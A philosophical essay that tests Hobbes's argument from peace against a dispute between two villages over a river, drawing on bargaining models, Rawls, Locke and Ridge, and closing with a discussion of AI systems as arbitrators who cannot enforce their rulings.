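Secret breaches are also hard for Hobbes, because someone who cheats secretly declares nothing. If the village sends half the labourers and blames a fever, it saves 5. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the neighbours find out and shut the sluices, its expected loss is only 3. The villagers are relying on other people's errors, as Hobbes would object, but they have allowed for the chance of being found out. His reply works better against a habit than against a single act, because a village that tried the same trick every year for twenty years would have only a 12 per cent chance of never being caught.

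### Covenants and the sword

Hobbes did not trust this reply to hold a society together. In chapter 17 he says that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and in chapter 15 he asks for a power that can threaten people with a punishment greater than anything they hope to gain by breaking their covenants. Even then, the Foole would weigh the punishment against his chance of being caught. If he would gain 5 and is caught one time in ten, the punishment has to be worse than a loss of 50 to deter him.

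The traveller cannot force the villages to obey her. Hobbes's sixteenth law requires people in a dispute to covenant to accept an arbitrator's ruling. But he also holds that a covenant of mutual trust is invalid if either side fears that the other will not perform, and that this fear is always present in the state of nature. So the villages' promise to obey her hardly binds them before anyone has opened the sluices. Once the upstream people have opened them, the promise of labour does bind, but Hobbes's reply to the Foole gives the upstream people no reason to go first.

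Splitting the exchange into instalments could make going first less risky. If the ruling requires a week of water for a few days of work, then another week for a few more days, neither side can lose more than one instalment. This requires work that can be spread over the summer, so it doesn't help with a harvest, when all the labour is due at once.

Ralph Cudworth, a Cambridge philosopher and fierce critic of Hobbes, argued in *The True Intellectual System of the Universe* (1678) that covenants can oblige people only if they already have a duty to keep their word. If nothing is just or unjust by nature, promises are only words, and a state founded on them has only force to support it. A second promise to keep the first would not help, because it would also depend on a duty to keep promises.

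Hobbes can answer that his third law of nature, which tells people to perform their covenants, comes before any particular covenant. He then concedes Cudworth's point about which comes first, and they are left disagreeing about what kind of rule the third law is. Hobbes calls it a rule of reason that forbids us to do anything destructive to our lives. Cudworth would say that this is advice, and that ignoring advice is not a breach of duty. If he is right, either the villages share a moral belief about promises, in which case the presupposition charge applies again, or they have no obligation to keep the award.

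Someone who wants only peace can accept the second possibility, because an award that obliges nobody can still preserve peace if each village does better by keeping the award than by fighting over it.

### Awards that both sides would rather keep

Political scientists who study war have a simple model for working out how often such an award exists. It is usually associated with James Fearon's work in the 1990s. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. Here A is the upstream village, B is the downstream village, and the prize is the river. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, but fighting harms both sides, whoever wins. Each side cares about its average result.

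Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs each side 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B. A will keep any award that gives it at least 0.4. B will keep any award that leaves it at least 0.2, so A can get up to 0.8. Any award that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore holds without trust or force. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change the strengths, beliefs or costs.

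| | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Awards to A that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins with chance 0.6; fighting costs each side 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| A wins with chance 0.9; cost 0.2 each | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Each side thinks it would win with chance 0.8; cost 0.2 each | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| Each side thinks it would win with chance 0.8; cost 0.5 each | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

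When the two villages agree on each side's chance of winning, the range of awards both would accept rather than fight is as wide as the total a war would waste for both, unless the range is cut off at 0 or 1. The judge can divide whatever they save by not fighting.

Even though many awards would hold, the villages still need a judge, because A wants 0.8, B wants to give it 0.4, and the crops are drying out while they haggle. Once the traveller picks one point in the range, each side can expect the other to settle for it. She can choose a fair point within the range, but if justice required giving A 0.3, which is outside it, a just ruling would start a war.

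The model also shows a problem with Hobbes's advice to draw lots for things that people cannot divide. Both villages might agree to a draw for the whole river, since an even chance of winning it is worth 0.5 to each. But the loser gets nothing, while fighting is worth 0.4 to A or 0.2 to B, so the loser will fight unless someone can enforce the result. Taking turns, which Hobbes also suggests, is safer here because each side always has something to lose.

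In the third row, both villages are too confident. Their estimates of their chances add up to 1.6, so they cannot both be right, but each still demands at least 0.6 of the river, and no division can give them both that much. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani 2015) cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that states go to war when they disagree about which is stronger and stop once they agree. A judge who could persuade both villages that A's real chance was 0.6 would restore the range in the first row.

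The fourth row gives Hobbes some support. The villages are just as overconfident as before, but war has become so costly that they can settle anyway. (In the first-strike game, a greater fear of being caught unprepared made war more likely. Here the cost falls on both sides whoever starts.)

### When one side grows stronger

Suppose the traveller awards A half the river when A's chance of winning a fight is 0.6. Ten years later A has twice as many fighting men, and its chance is 0.9. Fighting is now worth 0.7 to A, so the award of 0.5 no longer holds, although the traveller made no mistake and B has kept every term.

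If B foresees this, it may not wait ten years. Suppose the river will yield ten more harvests, each worth 1, and a war would settle who owns all of them. A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 after the first harvest. If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 = 3.8. If it waits, A could fight for the remaining nine harvests and expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.2 = 7.9, which leaves B at most 1.1. Even if A gave B all of this year's water, B would end up with only 2.1. So B attacks now, even though both sides know exactly how strong they are and neither wants a war for its own sake.

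A could prevent this war by promising not to press its advantage later, but only if B can believe the promise. When the time comes, though, A will be in the position the Foole favours, strong enough to neglect the power of other men.

### People who cannot threaten anyone

Now suppose that B could never win a fight, but that A would still lose 0.2 in winning one. Any award that gives A between 0.8 and 1 then holds. B might keep as much as 0.2, because A would lose at least as much by fighting for it as it would gain. But an award that leaves B nothing also holds, because fighting would only make B worse off.

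People left out of the model altogether do even worse. If a dozen elderly herders lived in a third settlement near the river mouth, the two villages could still divide the whole river equally between themselves. Neither village would have any reason to break that award, so it would keep the peace while leaving the herders without water.

Hobbes's fifth law of nature seems to help the herders. It tells people to accommodate themselves to others, and it condemns anyone who clings to things that are superfluous to him and necessary to somebody else. Hobbes's reason is that people in need will do all they can to get what keeps them alive, so whoever refuses them is guilty of the war that follows. That reason protects desperate people who can still fight, but it doesn't cover the herders, because no war will follow if they die of thirst.

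A village that starves its weak neighbours today may be at somebody's mercy tomorrow, so the strong sometimes have a reason to favour a general custom of sparing the weak. But if the herders will plainly never recover, the argument from peace gives nobody a reason to include them. Anyone who thinks they are owed water has to add a moral premise, and would be right to do so.

### A mere modus vivendi

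The philosopher John Rawls thought that a settlement resting only on self-interest or group interest could not last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) calls such a settlement "a mere modus vivendi", which depends on lucky circumstances. His alternative is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies all affirm the same conception of political justice as a moral view, each from within their own outlook.

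In the model, A's growth from 0.6 to 0.9 is the loss of luck that Rawls had in mind. His comparison is a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Each keeps the treaty for now but is ready to pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions change. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) quotes this comparison from Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*.

On Rawls's reading, Hobbes assumed that people are purely selfish without believing it. He thought the assumption accurate enough for his purposes, and in a country divided by sects he saw no other common ground to argue from. Rawls thinks modern democracies can do better because they have inherited three centuries of democratic thought and practice. Gibson (2014), in *Reading Rawls's Lectures on Hobbes's Leviathan*, argues that Rawls makes too much of the contrast between selfish and moral motives. Gibson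 thinks the main disagreement between Rawls and Hobbes is over whether people with conflicting beliefs can share a public standard of judgment. Hobbes thought they could not, so he left public judgment to a sovereign.

Either way, the two villages do not have three centuries to draw on. If Rawls is right, they need a shared conception of justice to make their peace secure, but they came to the traveller because they lacked one.

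Several philosophers have defended the modus vivendi against him. John Gray, in a passage quoted by Ferrara, treats toleration as a condition of peace, and not only as part of a liberal ideal. According to Basu, both Gray and David McCabe think that an overlapping consensus cannot make enough room for the variety of things people reasonably value. Gentile, in *Modus vivendi liberalism, practice-dependence and political legitimacy*, considers a reading of McCabe's version in which it needs only a convergence of reasons. Each group accepts the arrangement on its own grounds, whereas Rawls would ask for grounds they could all share. That would suit the villages, since one fears for its children and the other for its shrine.

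John Horton objects to the picture of an unstable balance of forces. He calls a modus vivendi "a mix of morality and power", and thinks people may accept an outcome more readily if they can see it as a rough compromise in which everyone has won something and given something up. This is probably true of most lasting settlements. But if the villagers keep the award partly because they think it a decent compromise, the argument no longer rests on self-interest alone. Basu likewise complains that these defenders, as a group, do not answer Rawls's claim about self-interest on its own, because they allow culture, norms and personal values among the grounds of agreement.

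Basu replies that the comparison with a treaty is mistaken, because a treaty leaves each state's power outside the agreement, whereas a democratic constitution distributes power itself. Citizens accept the constitution knowing that their party will sometimes lose, because they expect to gain over the long run. A faction that tries to keep power illegally needs many supporters, and other citizens have a selfish reason to resist it even when the first victims are strangers, since nobody will defend their rights later if they don't defend their neighbours' rights now.

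This is a good answer for constitutions, with one reservation. Basu relies on accounts of "self-enforcing" democracy, in which, by definition, everyone, in or out of power, has adequate reason to comply. She therefore shows that selfish citizens can sustain a stable democracy, but not how often they will, and she accepts that unforeseen shocks can destroy their reasons to cooperate. The villages, however, have a treaty rather than a constitution. A did not get its new fighting men from the traveller's award, and no third party will punish A for using them.

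They would be better off in a valley with more villages. Suppose that several others would come to B's aid, because each fears being next, and that this cuts A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5. Awards between 0.3 and 0.7 now hold, including the old award of 0.5. Hobbes's reply to the Foole also works best here, since A needs allies and the other villages are watching.

Time might help as well. Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus if its institutions worked well for long enough. Claudia Mills argues that he overrates shared principles as a source of stability and underrates a shared history of living together. If forty years of marriages and a common mill raised each side's losses from a war to 0.4, A would accept 0.5 even with a 0.9 chance of winning. Richard Dees is more doubtful. He says that a truce becomes something better only if the parties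 start valuing toleration for its own sake, and that historically they often haven't.

Rossi discusses both Mills and Dees in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy* (2010). He thinks Rawls's objection to a modus vivendi is chiefly moral, and that many commentators have mistaken it for a practical one. On this reading, Rawls wanted an agreement among free and equal citizens, but a modus vivendi can come about through coercion. Rossi concludes that a modus vivendi cannot justify political authority for liberals who base that authority on free consent. They might add a rule against coercion, but he thinks any rule strong enough to guarantee free consent in future would turn the arrangement into something very like Rawls's consensus.

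Rossi's criticism seems sound, but it does not undermine the villages' reason for keeping the award. He allows that someone might justify political power by the peace and stability it brings, without claiming that anyone freely consented. That justification is much closer to Hobbes, who thought that promises made out of fear could bind. The more serious objection is the practical one, that between two armed parties with no allies and no common government, an award lasts only about as long as the balance of strength that made it acceptable.

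### What a mediator can do without a sword

In the bargaining model, both sides either know who would win or are wrong about it. More often, each side knows its own strength, has to guess the other's, and has a reason to exaggerate its own. Hörner and colleagues ask what a third party can do about this. They use "arbitrator" for someone who can enforce her decisions and "mediator" for someone who, like the traveller, can only make proposals that either side may reject.

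To illustrate their model, suppose the villages dispute a harvest of 100, of which a war would destroy 20. Each village knows whether it is strong or weak, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is strong. Two villages of the same strength would end a war with 40 each, while a strong village would take 60 from a weak one and leave it 20. A strong village therefore expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 from fighting, and will refuse an even split of 50.

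The third party meets each village privately and asks how strong it is. If a claim to be strong simply brought a bigger share, weak villages would make it too, so she has to make the claim risky by sometimes letting the villages fight when both say they are strong. With these numbers, the best plan in that case is to let them fight five times in eight and propose an even split the other three.

When only one village is strong, an arbitrator would award it 57.5 and enforce the award. The traveller can't enforce anything, so a strong village that heard "57.5" would realise that its neighbour was weak and fight for 60. A king, or an AI system that enforced its own rulings, could forbid this.

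The traveller solves the problem by keeping the strong village uncertain about its neighbour's strength. She offers it 60 three times in four and an even split the rest of the time, so it gets 57.5 on average. Since she also proposes even splits to pairs of strong villages, a strong village that hears "fifty each" cannot tell whether its neighbour is strong or weak. On these numbers, the two are equally likely. Fighting would bring either 60 or 40, an average of 50, so the village gains nothing by refusing.

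War breaks out in 10 per cent of cases with either the arbitrator or the mediator. Hörner and colleagues prove that the two are equally effective across their whole model, whatever the numbers. Direct talks can lead to war more often. If the villages announced their strength to each other at a single conference, and both told the truth, the lowest rate of war they could achieve in this example would be about 13 per cent.

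The proof assumes that the mediator is unbiased, has no information of her own, keeps what she hears confidential, and has no money to add to a settlement. Most importantly, it assumes that she can commit herself to walking away. That is hard for someone who wants peace, since an even split would satisfy two villages that really are strong. But if villages knew she would always propose one, weak villages would claim to be strong too. Hörner and colleagues say that mediators who cannot make this commitment may do no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who could not make it would do worse still, because in their model the parties would never agree to go before her.

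The model also ends when the villages accept her proposal, so the result gives no protection against A's later growth in strength. Nor does it help the weak very much, since a strong village still usually gets 60.

Confidentiality rules out the open hearings and stated reasons that would help to expose a biased judge. Hörner and colleagues note that the World Trade Organization's settlement procedure, by contrast, requires full transparency of communications among the disputants. But if the traveller explained why she had proposed fifty each, a strong village would learn when its neighbour was weak, and it would fight. She needs secrecy to keep the peace without soldiers, but it would also let her favour her sister's village without anyone finding out.

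## Who limits the judge

If the villages gave the traveller an armed guard and promised to support it, she would no longer need secrecy. She could explain her rulings and open the sluices herself, but she could also seize the harvest of anyone who mentioned her sister. The villages might therefore set limits, such as letting her rule only on water and take no more than a tenth of anyone's crop. Hobbes argued that such a limit either has no force or makes whoever enforces it the new ruler.

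### A judge above the judge

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions), Hobbes lists opinions that destroy states. One is that the sovereign must obey the state's laws. He argues that putting the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above her with the power to punish her, and that judge is a new sovereign. By the same reasoning, a third must judge the second, "and so continually without end".

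Suppose the traveller says she collected a tenth of the crop, but the upstream people say she took an eighth, because she weighed the crop wet and took her share dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the ways to settle such a dispute. If each villager decides for herself, the villages may split into factions and fight. If a council of elders with limited powers decides, somebody will accuse the council of exceeding them. If the council's powers have no limits, the council is sovereign, and the villages have only moved the absolute power they were trying to avoid. Hobbes can accept this last outcome, because he cares much more that somebody has the final word than who has it.

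Hobbes doesn't think it helps to write down the judge's limits. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, he says that people misread short laws because a word or two has several meanings, and long laws because they contain more such words. Commentaries don't solve this, because they need further commentaries themselves. A crafty interpreter can give a law a sense that its author never intended, and then "the interpreter becomes the legislator". Hobbes therefore lets only the sovereign appoint interpreters.

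The sovereign cannot bind herself to a limit either, since Hobbes thinks nobody can oblige himself. In chapter 18, he argues that she is not a party to the covenant that makes her sovereign. If she were, and some subjects accused her of breaking it while others disagreed, no judge could settle the dispute and they would have to fight. He also warns rulers against accepting less power than peace requires, since they will look unjust when they later take back what they gave up. His example is William the Conqueror, whose oath to respect the liberty of the Church allowed the Pope, a century later, to support Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, against Henry II.

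### The judgment that subjects keep

Hobbes still leaves subjects some judgment of their own. In chapter 21, he says that nobody can give up by covenant the right to defend their own body. If the sovereign orders a man to kill himself, to stop eating or not to resist his attackers, the man may disobey, even if he was justly condemned. A subject need not confess to a crime unless he is sure of a pardon, and he may often avoid dangerous military service by sending a capable substitute. Hobbes considers men who run from battle out of fear dishonourable but not unjust, unless they had enlisted.

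Hobbes reconciles these liberties with absolute power by separating two promises. A subject who tells the sovereign "Kill me, or my fellow, if you please" has not promised to kill himself when she commands it. The sovereign may therefore rightly execute him, even though he may rightly resist. But nobody else may resist on his behalf, because that would take away the sovereign's means of protecting everyone. One villager struggling with the guards does not threaten the peace if the other ninety-nine stand aside.

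Some of the exceptions are harder to limit. If many people have rebelled and each expects death for it, Hobbes lets them join together to defend one another until the sovereign offers a pardon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he seems to allow resistance when people's families or even their honour are at stake. If people may disobey whenever an order dishonours them, then glory, one of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, can still cause conflict inside the state.

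Hobbes also says that subjects' obligation to obey lasts "as long, and no longer" than the sovereign's power to protect them. He adds that nature directs a man's obedience to wherever he *sees* protection, whether in his own sword or in another's. This seems to leave each subject to judge whether she is safe enough. If so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people may never really have left the state of nature. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism".

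Jean Hampton developed this complaint in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarises her as arguing that Hobbes's official theory requires people to give up all their rights, which makes their relation to the sovereign that of slaves to a master. Hampton replies that Hobbes's own psychology and ethics entail a right of self-defence that nobody can give up.

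A villager cannot use this right to defend herself unless she may also judge when she is in danger, and almost any command might affect her chances of survival. If she loses her water, for example, she may starve next winter. She will therefore obey only while she thinks obedience is safer, and the sovereign will have power only while enough people think so. On Hampton's view, this undoes the surrender, because the villagers have only lent the traveller their power and can take it back.

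In *Resisting the Scaffold*, Sheridan (2011) defends a much narrower reading. She accepts that people judge threats to their own safety, but only in strictly defined contexts, and she denies that they may judge the overall peace and security of the state. On this reading, a villager may resist her own execution but may not decide that the traveller's government is failing.

Hobbes's rule for dangerous orders is hard to fit into this reading. He says that a subject may refuse such an order unless refusing would defeat the purpose of setting up the sovereign, which is peace at home and defence against enemies. To apply this rule, a soldier must form some view of the public danger. Hobbes could let the sovereign apply it instead, but then it would excuse nobody the sovereign wanted to send.

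*Leviathan No More* (2016) argues instead that subjects keep a right to live "commodiously", or in reasonable comfort, as well as to survive. Rulers who violate this right cease to be sovereign, and their former subjects seek protection as each judges fit. One objection is that nobody could judge the ruler impartially. The article answers that Hobbes thinks no judge is ever impartial, because he traces all judgment back to appetite and aversion. This may be the right reading of Hobbes, but it will not reassure the villagers, who wanted a judge because their own biased judgments were leading them to war.

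The article also observes that people can act only on the protection they *perceive*. Suppose the traveller needs 70 of her 100 guards to keep raiders out. After one bad night, 25 of them lose confidence in her and go home to protect their families. The remaining 75 are enough, but if ten of these leave too because they expect further desertions, she has only 65. The first deserters' mistaken belief that she was too weak has then come true because they acted on it.

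Hampton has shown that people never hand over their judgment completely. Her criticism is weaker against a Hobbesian who claims only that people usually have a reason to obey. A villager who loses faith in the traveller gains little by disobeying while everyone else obeys, so the arrangement can survive much private doubt as long as people do not all act on it at once.

### Foxes and lions

John Locke thought people would be foolish to make the surrender even if they could. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he compared them to someone who takes care to avoid polecats and foxes but thinks it safe to be devoured by lions. A neighbour may rob or kill me, but I can watch him, bar my door or call my friends. An absolute ruler has an army, and I have promised not to help anyone who resists her. Locke concluded that the state of nature would be better than absolute rule.

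Hobbes can't dismiss Locke's comparison as an appeal to justice or liberty, because it relies only on the fear of being killed. The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose each villager's chance of dying violently in any year is 3 per cent without a common judge, 0.5 per cent under a decent sovereign, and 10 per cent under a murderous one. If *r* is the chance that the sovereign is murderous, the average risk under a sovereign is 0.5(1 − *r*) + 10*r*, or 0.5 + 9.5*r*, per cent. This is below 3 per cent only if *r* is less than about 0.26. The villagers should therefore accept an absolute ruler if they think one in ten is murderous, but not if they think one in three is.

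Hobbes would consider a murderous ruler unlikely, because he thought a ruler's strength depends on the strength of her subjects, so she gains nothing by destroying them. He also suspected that many people were irrationally afraid of strong government. He called this fear "tyrannophobia" and compared it to a rabies patient's fear of water, because he thought people in a troubled monarchy hate the strong ruler they most need.

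His first point has some force, since a traveller who killed the farmers would soon have nothing to eat. But a ruler can profit from killing *some* of her subjects, especially those who might organise against her, and several twentieth-century governments killed millions of their own people and stayed in power. The argument from peace therefore cannot show that every sovereign is better than none. It gives people a reason to submit only if they have grounds to think that the ruler, or kind of ruler, is less dangerous than the war she would prevent.

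### Gauthier's two repairs

On Gauthier's reading, the arbiter's judgment replaces the citizens' own, which makes a bad arbiter especially dangerous. To reduce this danger, he proposes limiting the questions on which her judgment replaces theirs and letting citizens reconsider the arrangement.

The first repair would let the villages hand over questions about water and keep questions about worship. But people also fight over which questions are about water and which are about worship. Suppose the upstream priest declares it a sin to open the sluices during a holy week. The traveller will call this a dispute about water, and the priest will call it one about worship. Hobbes describes the same problem in chapter 29, where he says that churchmen who claim the right to say what is sin also claim the right to say what is law, so every subject has two masters who both expect obedience.

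Letting the villagers reconsider their choice looks more promising. Suppose they vote after every fifth harvest on whether to keep the traveller. Between votes they treat her rulings as final, so they do not reopen the dispute whenever somebody loses a case. If the chance to dismiss a murderous judge cuts the average risk under such a judge from 10 per cent a year to 5, the villagers can accept the traveller as long as *r* is below about 0.56, more than double the earlier figure.

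Hobbes would say this only moves sovereignty. In chapter 26 he argues that anyone with a right to dissolve a parliament also has a right to control it. By that reasoning, the voters are the real sovereign and the traveller is their officer. Hobbes could accept this, since he allows an assembly to be sovereign. But 300 people live upstream and only 200 live downstream, so a bare majority could keep a judge who always ruled for the upstream village, and nobody would limit the majority.

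The voters also need a standard for assessing her. Equity is the obvious one, since Hobbes says it binds even sovereigns. But according to Gauthier, if the sovereign's word is final and her judgment counts as right reason for everyone, citizens seem to have no public standard for judging her inequitable.

Hobbes tries to hold both that a sovereign can violate equity and that no subject has the standing to hold her to it. He says that any judge, even a sovereign, can err about equity, and that a judge who later thinks a contrary ruling more equitable must give it in the next such case. He also says that King David acted against equity when he had the innocent Uriah killed. But in Hobbes's view David did no injury to Uriah, who had authorised whatever the king did, and wronged only God. On this account, a downstream villager who calls a ruling inequitable may be right, but she is still only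 giving her private opinion.

### Ridge's dilemma

Ridge (1998), in *Hobbesian public reason*, argues that people in a Hobbesian predicament would have no good arbiter to choose. With the regress filled in, his argument runs:

1. People want an arbiter because acting on private judgment leads to violence.
2. An arbiter with unlimited authority is too dangerous to authorise.
3. An arbiter with limited authority is safer only if something checks whether she keeps to the limits.
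4. She cannot reliably check herself, and if another arbiter checks her, the same problem arises about him.
5. So citizens have to check her by their private judgment, which was the cause of the conflict.

Ridge's second step is close to Locke's objection. Judging by the figures above, it seems to hold for many possible rulers but not all. Someone who faces near-certain massacre by her neighbours may have good reason to authorise almost anybody. But most people are not so desperate, and for them the dilemma is serious. Its last step is a problem for both of Gauthier's repairs, because somebody has to decide whether a question lies within the arbiter's scope and whether the arbiter deserves to stay.

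But Ridge does not accept the regress as Hobbes presents it. Hobbes assumes that no rule is clear enough to limit a sovereign without an interpreter. Ridge objects that if this were true of every rule, it would also be true of the sovereign's commands. Suppose the traveller orders the upstream village to open the sluices on the first of May. If the villagers needed an interpreter to understand this, they would need another to understand the interpreter, and nobody could ever obey her. Hobbes has to suppose that they can understand the order without one, but then they can also understand a rule that she may not take more than a tenth of their crop.

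Hobbes grants much of this in his discussion of written law. He says that people can consult the public registers before they act to learn whether the act would be a crime, and that they act wrongly if they don't. If the same registers described the ruler's duties, people could presumably read those too.

A defender of Hobbes can say that a living sovereign, unlike a written rule, can answer questions. This is an advantage in hard cases, and Hobbes compares her to Alexander, who cut the Gordian knot when he could not untie it. But her answers are also made of words, so the villagers must understand some of them without further help.

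Clear limits also weaken the last step of the dilemma, because private judgments cause conflict only when they differ. Suppose the traveller has to back down whenever at least eight of ten households resist her together, and each household judges independently whether she has broken the rule. If the rule forbids an "unreasonable" levy, each household might have a 60 per cent chance of judging a large one to be a breach, and the chance that at least eight do so is only about 17 per cent. If the limit is instead a tenth of the crop, with both the crop and the levy weighed dry, each household might have a 95 per cent chance of recognising a breach, and the chance that at least eight do so rises to about 99 per cent. Households that agree may still not resist, since each would rather let the others take the risk. A written constitution, including one for an AI arbiter, would need some clear limits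 of this kind.

### Principles before judges

In Hobbes's account, people first choose a sovereign, who then decides the public rules. Ridge's alternative is for people to authorise public principles first and then appoint arbitrators under them. The villages might agree that each gets at least a third of the river in a dry month and that neither may close the sluices for more than three days. They could then ask the traveller to decide the cases these principles leave unclear.

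The order matters because it determines where the traveller's authority comes from. Under Hobbes's arrangement, if she gave the whole river to the upstream village, that would become the rule. Under Ridge's, she would be breaking the principles her authority depends on, and the downstream people could see this without appointing a judge above her. They would still use their private judgment, but only on whether she had broken the principles, which is a narrower question than who deserves the water. Many disputes would fall well within the principles, and in those the villages would still have reason to treat her ruling as final.

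The obvious objection is that the villages went to the traveller because they could not agree on any principle. If they now have to choose one before they have a judge, the argument from peace seems to need the shared values it was supposed to do without. The presupposition charge would then apply to Ridge even if it did not apply to Hobbes. "A third in a dry month" may sound modest, but the upstream people will ask why newcomers should get anything, and the downstream people why it is not half.

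Ridge answers that principles can evolve from practice, so people don't always have to agree on a principle before they live by it. Two villages that share a stream may fall into a habit of taking water on alternate days and come to expect it of each other. Later they can state the habit as a rule and ask a judge to apply it.

This could work without a shared view of justice. Suppose two villages share water, and each does best under a different rule. If both take alternate days, the upstream village gets 60 and the downstream village gets 50. If both take alternate weeks, upstream gets 50 and downstream gets 60. If they follow different rules, they clash at the sluices and each gets 10. Let *s* be the probability a village assigns to its neighbour using alternate days. For the downstream village, days are worth 50*s* + 10(1 − *s*) and weeks are worth 10*s* + 60(1 − *s*), so days are better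 if *s* is above 5/9. For the upstream village, days are better if *s* is above 4/9. If last summer's practice makes both villages 60 per cent confident that the other will use days again, both will use days, even if the downstream people still think weeks would be fairer.

This is a good answer to the presupposition charge, since the villages need only matching expectations. But it helps only if neither village would rather fight than follow the practice, and only if they had enough peace for a practice to form. Hobbes would doubt that they had. He also holds that a custom is law only because the sovereign has let it stand, however long people have followed it, so in a valley with no sovereign the practice would not be law. Ridge can reply that the villagers themselves authorise the principle when they agree to let a judge apply it.

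An evolved practice can also reflect little more than who was stronger when it began. If the upstream people had walls and the downstream people had none, the habit might have settled at nine days for upstream and one for downstream. That split could be stable, and the downstream people would have a prudential reason to follow it, but no reason to think it fair. The herders near the river mouth might be left out entirely.

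Even if a practice is fairly equal, the two villages may not learn the same principle from it. Suppose they have taken water on alternate days for thirty years, while the river ran evenly. Then one summer, storms send the water down in bursts, mostly on the upstream village's days. The upstream people think the principle was always equal days, and the downstream people think it was always equal water. Both principles fit everything the villages did before that summer. The traveller can choose between them, but the practice gives her no reason to prefer either, and each village will probably favour the one that matches its own idea of fairness.

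## An AI system as arbitrator without power to enforce

Suppose the villages cannot agree on a traveller to choose between equal days and equal water, and somebody suggests asking an AI system instead. It would read both sides' arguments and publish a ruling, but it could not open the sluices. Hobbes's argument might give the villages a reason to accept the ruling, because they have no sovereign. The argument would add very little for most people in modern countries, who already have one.

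### Where there is no sovereign

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a judge's ruling is authentic because she gives it on the sovereign's authority, not because it is her own opinion. If a sovereign appointed an AI system to decide parking cases, its rulings would bind drivers for the same reason. Drivers would not need a separate argument for obeying a machine, because their reason for obeying the sovereign would also apply to the system's rulings.

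A state may equally decide that only people should judge. Quebec's courts adopted guidelines to this effect in 2026. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that the guidelines let judges use generative AI for some supporting tasks but not for reasoning, assessing evidence or deliberating. The argument from peace gives no reason to prefer this rule or its opposite, as long as people accept whoever makes the rule.

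Private arbitration inside a state is much the same. Two firms that quarrel over a roof may choose their own arbitrator, but the winner can usually ask a court to enforce the award. The loser does not pay out of fear of violent death. Hobbes's argument is needed only among parties with no common power over them, such as states or the factions in a civil war.

Hobbes thought that states needed a judge less than individuals did, because kings protect their subjects' work. Chapter 17 suggests when this might stop being true. Hobbes says there that a small group is never secure, because a small addition to its enemy's numbers can decide a fight, which tempts the enemy to attack. A group is large enough to be secure when its enemy's advantage is too slight to settle the outcome. Large kingdoms could often meet this condition, since a thousand extra soldiers would not decide a war between them.

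Nuclear weapons remove most of the protection that Hobbes said kings gave their subjects, because an army at the border cannot stop a missile aimed at a city behind it. War would now be at least as terrible for subjects as the state of nature, but it need not be more likely. Suppose two states can each retaliate after any attack. Peace is worth 3, as in the earlier first-strike game, attacking a peaceful rival is worth −95, a war that both sides start is worth −99, and being caught unprepared is worth −100. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 103*p* − 100 and attacking is worth 4*p* − 99. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/99, so the two states can keep the peace with almost no trust.

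Suppose each side thinks that AI will soon let an attacker find and destroy its rival's missiles before launch. Attacking a peaceful rival would go unpunished, so it is worth 2, as in the river case. Assume that a war both sides start is worth −50, since each would destroy some of the other's missiles. Attacking is then worth 52*p* − 50, and holding back is better only if *p* is above 50/51, or about 98 per cent. Nobody knows whether AI will ever make such an attack possible, but a government only has to fear that it might. An AI breakthrough would be like Hobbes's small addition, because a state that expected to fall behind would have the same motive to strike early as a village whose neighbour was growing stronger.

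A race to build AI could therefore give states a much stronger reason to want a judge than nuclear weapons alone do, but so far they have settled for less. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Through such a channel, one government can ask the other whether a suspicious intrusion was an accident, which may raise *p*. But it does not have to believe the answer, and the channel provides no judge if the two disagree about what happened.

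An AI system might suit some of these disputes better than a person. Suppose two states agree not to train AI systems above a certain size, and one accuses the other of breaking the limit. The accused state won't show its research records to a human inspector, because she would remember them. An AI system could examine the records on the accused state's own machines and release only a ruling, and the state could then delete the system. The parties could also program the system to leave talks when an agreed plan requires it, a commitment that a human mediator who wants peace finds hard to keep. Neither advantage matters much unless both states regard the system as impartial.

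### Hobbes's good judge

Later in chapter 26, Hobbes lists what makes a good judge. She understands equity and does not care about unnecessary wealth or rank. When judging, she can set aside fear, anger, hatred, love and compassion. She listens patiently and attentively, and remembers and applies what she has heard. The list does not include legal learning. Hobbes points out that the English Lords judged the most difficult cases although few of them had studied much law, and that juries of ordinary men decided questions of law as well as fact.

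An AI system looks promising as a judge who disregards wealth and passion, since nobody can bribe it with a horse or threaten its children. But Hobbes wants a judge to set her passions aside because they would distort her rulings, and emotional language can distort a machine's rulings even if the machine feels nothing. In its survey of earlier work, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that language models used as judges favour some answers because of their sentiment or length. A village might therefore gain by submitting a long, emotional account of its thirst.

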